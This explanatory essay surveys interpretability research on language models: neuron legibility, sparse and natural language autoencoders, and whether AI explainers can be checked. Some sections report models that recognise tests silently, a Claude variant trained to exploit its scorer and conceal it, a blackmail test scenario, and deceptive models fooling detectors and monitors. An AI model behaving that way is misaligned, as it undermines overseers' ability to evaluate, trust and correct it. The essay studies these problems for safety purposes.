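In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that people can already make sense of most neurons in today's language models. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, spread widely and drew quick objections. If he is right, most individual neurons respond to things people already have words for, and few respond to alien concepts.

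The essay disputes the reasoning that led many researchers to give up on neurons. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which features overlap on the same neurons. On that view, the mix of things that share a neuron is almost arbitrary, and researchers have to untangle the activations with a sparse autoencoder before they can study them. Cammarata used to hold this view too.

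### The estimate of 90%

In most current language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, a gate g and a value u. Its activation is

a = s(g) × u,

where s is a fixed function that stays close to zero when g is strongly negative. The neuron then adds a × w to the model's running list of numbers, where w is a list that training has fixed. When the gate is open, a can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can push the model in two opposite directions. Cammarata calls these directions the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

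He studied Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% made no sense yet. He reports similar results for much larger models, such as Kimi K3.

The audits used a tool that infers from the surrounding text what a neuron responds to, and the results depend on several of the auditor's choices. A neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, so an auditor who counts weak activations will find more functions than one who ignores them. An auditor also has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. The tool also made mistakes. Because it looked only at the text before a word, it listed some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was often detecting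 that "boat" came next. Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations in small samples and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any single score as precise.

Cammarata had earlier started an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable. The model, the tools and the question have all changed since then, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much more legible models have become. The OpenAI project scored how well its descriptions predicted activations, while the new audits tested whether a pole had one main job. Researchers could separate these causes by running the new audit on GPT-2.

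Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron began training as a detector of the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things. This explanation needs evidence from training, because an imaginative person can link almost any two concepts by a chain of small steps. Cammarata has watched neurons grow in this way, which makes his account of the "diy" neuron more convincing than one based only on the finished neuron.

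### Cats, cars and superposition

The most famous mixed neuron, in the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that both share. Researchers could test this by showing the network V shapes on other objects. If Cammarata is right, these should also activate the neuron, which there would be no reason to expect from superposition.

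Cammarata also reexamines the circuit that he and Chris Olah used to introduce superposition. In it, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature wherever it had room, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it, and that he knows of no second published circuit like it. Storing a feature that no later neuron recovers would be useless to the network, which is a good reason to doubt the original example.

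His strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were easily interpretable in a version with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts that they would instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron. But InceptionV1 is an image classifier, which has a much narrower task than a language model.

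Even if a language model's neurons were clean, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. Google's largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and they all add to a running list of only a few thousand numbers, so the directions they add can't all be at right angles to one another. Either many neurons add the same few thousand things, or the things they add overlap in the list, as they would under superposition.

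A combination of neurons could also carry a feature that none of them carries alone. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so even if every neuron has one clear role, the pairs alone could carry many more features. Cammarata acknowledges that nobody knows how much these combinations matter. The evidence so far weakens superposition as an explanation of why neurons look mixed, but it doesn't settle whether networks use superposition in the running list or across groups of neurons.

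### What a neuron adds

A neuron that responds to several unrelated inputs may still have only one effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One of its neurons adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

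Shone did this work in the Anthropic Fellows Program with Dunlap of Anthropic. They used a tool called the J-lens to interpret the list w that each neuron adds. They then tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, although earlier work had suggested that a model's representation of a concept changes from layer to layer.

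Facts were spread across more neurons, so the researchers usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still see the connection.

This supports Cammarata's view that neurons seldom mix concepts arbitrarily, but it doesn't confirm his 90%, because that figure is a share of poles and the 1% is a share of sampled cases. The two studies can also give different results for the same neuron. The "John" neuron passes Shone and Dunlap's test because it adds one thing, but an auditor who looked at what activates it might record two jobs, one for software and one for scripture.

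*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the second half of the study, tested the neurons on practical tasks. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. So the labels are good enough to be useful, though a classifier that nobody needs to understand is often better for detection.

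### From a hunch to a test

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Potts's first point was fair when he made it, at least about language models, because Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

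Goodfire answered part of this question in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

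Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. In the second, an AI used them to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The third test removed a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired.

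These results are much better than the OpenAI project's, but random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron is active. Of 100,000 passages, the neuron is active in 100, and the judge finds 95 of them. It also wrongly picks 4,995 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 2% of the passages it picks are real cases. The simulation test is harder to pass by luck, but it leaves the rest of the network running normally. Someone who replaced every neuron with its description would have to deal with all the errors at once.

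### How 90% and 0.01% could both be true

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *Media Monitor* reports the figure without explaining what it measures. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true of the same model if they measure different things.

Four neurons in successive layers might be labelled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "Austin". Each could affect any later one, so there are six possible links. Each link may be present or absent, which gives 2⁶, or 64, possible diagrams, and all of them fit the labels equally well. In some of them the model goes through Texas to reach Austin, and in others it goes straight from Dallas to Austin, so people can't work out which it does from the labels alone.

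The gap grows quickly in a larger network. Suppose a model has a million neurons, and each responds strongly to 1,000 earlier ones. Suppose also that people have labelled 90% of the poles, and that 100 careful studies have each worked out what 900 connections do. (All these numbers are invented.)

| What someone counts | Total | Explained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poles with a correct label | 2 million | 1.8 million | 90% |
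| Important connections with a tested explanation | 1 billion | 90,000 | 0.009% |

Hilton may have had some other measure in mind, and a count of connections is also flawed, because many connections may follow a common pattern that one explanation covers, and people may not care about most of the others. But Potts's second point holds even after the November results. A person who knows what nearly every neuron responds to still has to work out how the neurons produce an answer. Labels help with that, since it is easier to form a hypothesis about "Texas" than about neuron 2,760. Cammarata himself says that some people have taken his claims too far and that his findings are not a full solution.

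### What sparse autoencoders lose

Researchers who study neurons work on the model itself, while those who use a sparse autoencoder work on a reconstruction of the model's activations, which is never exact. They usually measure the effect of the error by putting the reconstructed activations back into the model and seeing how much its loss rises.

Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that using one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which could lower performance further.

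Common ways of reporting the loss hid this. Suppose a model's loss L falls with its training compute C according to

L = 1.7 + k / C^0.15,

where k is a constant and the other figures are round numbers for illustration. If the model's loss is 2.0, training it with a tenth of the compute would give 1.7 + 0.3 × 10^0.15, or about 2.12. An autoencoder that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.12 therefore does as much harm as losing 90% of the compute. Researchers often compared this with the loss after replacing the activations with zeros, which might be 10. By that measure the autoencoder recovers

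(10 − 2.12) / (10 − 2.0) = 98.5%

of the performance. Leo Gao agreed with Bushnaq that this measure gives misleadingly large numbers. Nanda agreed in general but said the right curve is hard to find for a given model, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors. These estimates are two years old and don't show how much the best autoencoders lose today.

The same arithmetic applies to neurons. On this curve, a 2.9% rise from 2.0 is equivalent to training with about a third of the compute. Tigges and colleagues call the effect of removing 92.2% of the activations modest, and it is small compared with Bushnaq's figures for autoencoders. But the weak activations may not be negligible.

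The main argument for autoencoders was that they describe each token with a few features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give an equally sparse description, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through them. If that holds generally, autoencoders have lost much of their advantage. Good scores for an autoencoder's features are also weak evidence by themselves, since features from untrained networks can score similarly.

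### Training networks to be readable

Leo Gao's team at OpenAI tried another approach in 2025, training transformers to have simple circuits from the start. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron is connected to every number in the running list. Gao's team forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. A person can examine every connection in a small circuit, which addresses the part of the problem that labels leave unsolved. To find a circuit, the team removed everything the model didn't need for one task, such as closing a quotation in computer code. The remaining circuit was often small enough to follow by hand.

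With fewer non-zero weights, a model of a given size has simpler circuits but predicts text less well. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Qwen3-32B has hundreds or thousands of times as many. For now, the most readable language models are small ones that few people would choose to use, and finding a circuit in one of them doesn't establish how a commercial model does the same task.

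### Does size make models harder to read?

Older evidence suggested that larger models are harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its automatic descriptions worked less well for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. That result is now dated, since both the models and the tools that wrote the descriptions have changed.

The widest recent comparison is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, it measures how many neurons someone must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's study. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many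 neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Weights | Growth in weights | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
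| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading these neurons at one second each would take about four hours for a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and more than three days in the largest. By this measure, larger models take more work to read, but the work grows more slowly than model size. The measure doesn't account for whether each neuron is harder to understand in larger models. The comparison between sizes is also inexact because a 2.9% rise in loss may mean a different drop in ability in a large model than in a small one.

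The study also qualifies Goodfire's sparsity result. Tigges and colleagues tested a model with a shared expert that is always on, and they left that expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included its neurons in the count, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% when all the neurons were ranked together. Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. If the router sends an expert only certain kinds of token, that expert's neurons will look selective whatever they do. In two other mixture-of-experts models, an ordinary method of grouping similar tokens made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

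Cammarata's results point the other way. He found image models legible at every size he trained, and he reports similar figures for language models of very different sizes. But he hasn't published a series of language models judged by the same auditor using the same rule. The blogger testingthewaters writes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models whose designs are secret.

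Capability is a separate question from size, because developers can make a model more capable without making it larger. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models do and what people understand about them risks widening as models grow, but this is a concern, not a measurement. Some direct evidence concerns the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who rely on written reasoning can therefore see less of how these models reach an answer. This makes it more important to read the models' internals, but doesn't show that the internals have become harder to read.

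Lindsey gives this concern first when explaining why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from trying to decompose models completely. Google DeepMind's team made the same shift a year earlier. Both teams now put more effort into methods that can help with safety soon.

Researchers have not established a trend in readability for language models as a whole. The number of important neurons per token rises with size in the four dense families, but nobody has shown whether people understand a smaller share of those neurons, or of the connections between them, in larger or more capable models. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same audit to every size in a family and then test how well the labels predict the effects of interventions. inneratom-ai is conducting a study that will test Cammarata's 90% figure.

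## Can machines do the understanding for us?

A person would need days to read the important neurons behind a single token in a large model. AI can read much faster, so researchers want to hand over some or all of this work. They disagree about what people should get from it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants an algorithm to use the explanations without anyone reading them. Anthropic has trained models to translate activations into English. Been Kim and colleagues want each model to teach people about itself in conversation.

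### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center's plan starts with a detector, built from AI models, that marks each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. One process searches for the kinds of input that make a catastrophic output most likely, while training changes the model to make such outputs less likely. The search and the training both need an estimate of the probability of a catastrophic output, and the center wants an algorithm to calculate that probability from a formal explanation of the model.

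People would have to understand why the algorithm's estimates are reliable, but they wouldn't have to understand the model itself. That could be easier, because one mathematical argument might cover every model of a given design. But nobody yet has a reliable algorithm of this kind for a trained language model. The estimates also depend on the detector, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could fool it. A low estimate would then mean only that the detector rarely flags a problem.

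*Agentic-imodels* (2026) also replaces the human reader with AI agents and designs models that are easy for agents to read. It leaves open how far its readability tests apply to people.

### Translating activations into words

A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks. The verbalizer describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made both networks from copies of the Claude model they wanted to explain.

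The team gives the verbalizer a prompt that asks for a description, and puts the activation h where the list of numbers for one token would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor, a copy of the model that stops at the layer h came from, reads them and returns its own list of numbers, ĥ. The score for the pair is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

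where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never seen an activation in place of a token. The team therefore first asked Claude to read passages and guess what a language model would be thinking at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions and gets a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from them. A penalty keeps its writing close to the original style. The finished pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions also became more informative during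 training.

A good score is evidence because the reconstructor never sees h, so it can do better than guessing the average only if the description contains something that varies with the activation. Training also tends to remove text that doesn't help. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) added the same sentence, a call to destroy Carthage, to each of Claude's guesses. The verbalizer learned to write it every time, but stopped within 100 steps of the main training.

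### What the descriptions revealed

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched for and found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

They also used descriptions to change what a model did. When they gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, the description suggested that Claude planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words too, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although only about half of the attempts worked.

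The most important use for safety was to find out whether Claude recognised tests without saying so. The team described the activations at 50 tokens in each response, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 4% of responses in ordinary coding sessions. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate, as the team expected.

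Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out another explanation for these results. The activations might reflect only that a prompt looks artificial or is laid out like a benchmark. More realistic prompts would weaken that signal too. So the experiments show that something in Claude distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that Claude believes it is being tested.

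### How a good score can mislead

Šekrst and Geld mainly argue that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. They imagine a description something like "active on words like 'sorry', because the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to reproduce the activation. If so, a description that replaced the second half with a false explanation of the activation's purpose could score about the same.

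Zhang and Turner asked Claude to write false statements instead of honest guesses, then trained an autoencoder for a small Qwen model on those false statements. Although 99.3% of the autoencoder's claims about the text were implausible, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally. Claude had still quoted the last word of each passage correctly, and an autoencoder that described little more than the end of the passage scored 0.67. A few true details may therefore account for most of the score.

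The normally trained version was not much more truthful, with only 7.6% of its claims plausible. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better. Its claims about a text's theme were plausible 64% of the time, and its claims about specific details were plausible 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise looking for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims.

More training doesn't necessarily reduce unsupported claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, though the descriptions also became more useful. In the autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, at least 76% of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet an AI given only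 the description could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues limited the growth in unsupported claims by rewarding descriptions for narrowing down the whole range of possible activations, not only for reconstructing a single activation.

These figures measure how well the descriptions match the text, not how well they match the model's internal state. Nothing in the English prompt suggested that the user was Russian, so a judge would have marked that claim as unsupported, even though the claim was a good clue to what the model had inferred. Comparing a description with the text can catch many invented claims, but it can't distinguish a false claim about the model from a true report of the model's mistake.

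Even true descriptions may not help anyone predict behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* asked AI agents whether a particular edit to a prompt would change what a model did. Agents that could consult a natural language autoencoder did no better than agents that saw only the conversation. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders didn't help either. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also found that reconstructing activations more accurately doesn't necessarily reproduce behaviour better.

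### Learning from the model in conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model should act as a teacher. In agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative in helping someone understand it, over several turns of conversation, by keeping track of what that person knows. For example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but not long-term positional play, and set puzzles to teach it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had only a fixed set of puzzles and couldn't ask questions.

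Of the three proposals, only this one aims to improve the person's own understanding. Kim and colleagues value that understanding for its own sake, because they want people to keep up with models that may soon know much more than people do. They suggest testing it by asking people to predict the model's judgments on new cases, but such tests are hard to repeat because each person's replies change the lesson.

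A teacher also has to know the subject, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often don't know why they behave as they do. They think a model and a person might work out the reasons together. A deceptive model is a more serious problem, because it could teach people something false. Kim and colleagues suggest questioning the model while researchers change its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. The model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers see inside it. This is an idea for future research. For high-stakes safety work, they generally recommend methods that can inspect the model without its cooperation.

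### Who checks the explainer?

The verbalizer is a language model as large as the one it describes. If it writes that Claude suspects it is being tested, anyone who can't check this has to trust the verbalizer. They could ask another AI why the verbalizer wrote it, but then they would have to trust that AI. To stop this regress, people need a check whose result doesn't depend on the AI giving the explanation.

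Such a test is possible because checking an explanation is often easier than finding it. *Would this change your answer?* describes a case in which Gemma 3 was asked to explain some code. In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers that a function returns. An AI investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the investigator changed them to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Anyone can repeat this experiment without trusting the investigator, and a whole investigation costs one or two dollars. But the experiment shows which part of the prompt matters, not what happens inside Gemma. It also covers only the edits that someone tries.

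Claims about hidden aims are harder to check, and Šekrst and Geld object that these are the claims people most need to check. They suggest changing a claim in the description and seeing whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations, as they did with the rabbit, and see whether the model behaves as the claim implies.

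Agreement between independent explainers can help too. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In every run of standard training, the verbalizer, which writes descriptions, and the reconstructor, which reads them, developed private codes. For instance, the verbalizer might write "mirror" when the object was a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn that "mirror" meant lamp. When Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had never been trained with that verbalizer, false wording that had helped the original reconstructor helped much less, while true wording still worked.

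Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score, which suggests little use of codes in their own autoencoders. That test might miss a code like "mirror", since a French description would still mention a mirror. Independent explainers are also hard to get, because two that start as copies of the same model, or learn from the same guesses by Claude, may make the same mistakes.

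Researchers can also test explainers on models whose hidden aims are already known. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. AI auditors using a natural language autoencoder could discover the hidden aim without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, the team placed the autoencoder at a layer where previous work had found signs of the aim. Explanations from autoencoders at a later layer included some of the model's odd habits but not the reason for them. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

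Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* tested three kinds of tool that had helped auditors find planted behaviour, but none helped predict behaviour that had arisen naturally. Finding a planted secret is therefore a minimum requirement for an explainer, and weak evidence that it will find an unknown one.

Dingeto proposes changing the model instead of the verbalizer. Extra training keeps chosen information in a form that a simple probe can read, so people can check the verbalizer's claims against the probe's output. On a language model with 160 million weights, this check still caught most false claims even when they had been edited to get a high reconstruction score. But developers have to choose the information in advance, which is difficult if they don't know what a model might hide.

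### What partial understanding is good for

Neel Nanda used to think that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The argument is that a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal workings seems much harder. In 2025 Nanda rejected this argument because it holds tests of behaviour and tools for reading a model's internals to different standards. Both have serious flaws, and the tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Unless there is a breakthrough, Nanda expects neither approach to detect deception reliably in a system far more intelligent than people, and recommends combining them.

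Suppose, for illustration, that behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and an internal monitor misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, only 6% of deceptive models will get past both. That is a large improvement, but still far from the 99.9% reliability that Nanda tentatively suggests as a standard. If every model that gets past the tests also gets past the monitor, 20% will get past both, and the monitor adds nothing.

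Partial understanding is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. The descriptions that mentioned Russian were valuable because they led researchers to the faulty training data, which confirmed the suspicion. A description that mentions nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. In one test, which gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Claude openly wrote that it might be in a test in more responses than the autoencoder flagged. The team had sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, and even descriptions of tokens next to Claude's remark didn't mention it. Describing every token is impractical for long conversations, because each description takes about 500 tokens to write.

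Suzuki and Wang conclude from their theorem that governments should write AI rules that assume explanations will always be incomplete. Explaining only the parts that matter is sensible for a company that wants to know why its model answers in Russian. This approach helps less with a hidden danger, because people may not know which parts matter until they have found the danger. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

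One possible reply is that some assurances require a person who understands the model. Suppose an AI auditor reports that a model has no hidden aims. Whoever decides whether to release the model has to judge whether the auditor looked for the right things and whether its evidence will still apply when people use the model in new ways. A person who can't follow the explanation can only pass on the auditor's verdict. Barbiero and colleagues offer some hope of avoiding this. They report language models that meet their conditions for interpretability and are as accurate as comparable opaque ones. However, their definition allows the intended reader to be another AI, so developers who want a person to understand the model have to require that themselves.

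The reply is strongest where nobody can state precisely what a machine should check. Mathematicians can rely on a computer to check a proof too long for anyone to read because they understand the theorem and the rules of proof. Nobody has yet stated "This model has no hidden aims" precisely enough for a machine to check. Until someone does, a person has to judge whether the evidence supports it, which requires understanding at least how the evidence relates to the model's behaviour.
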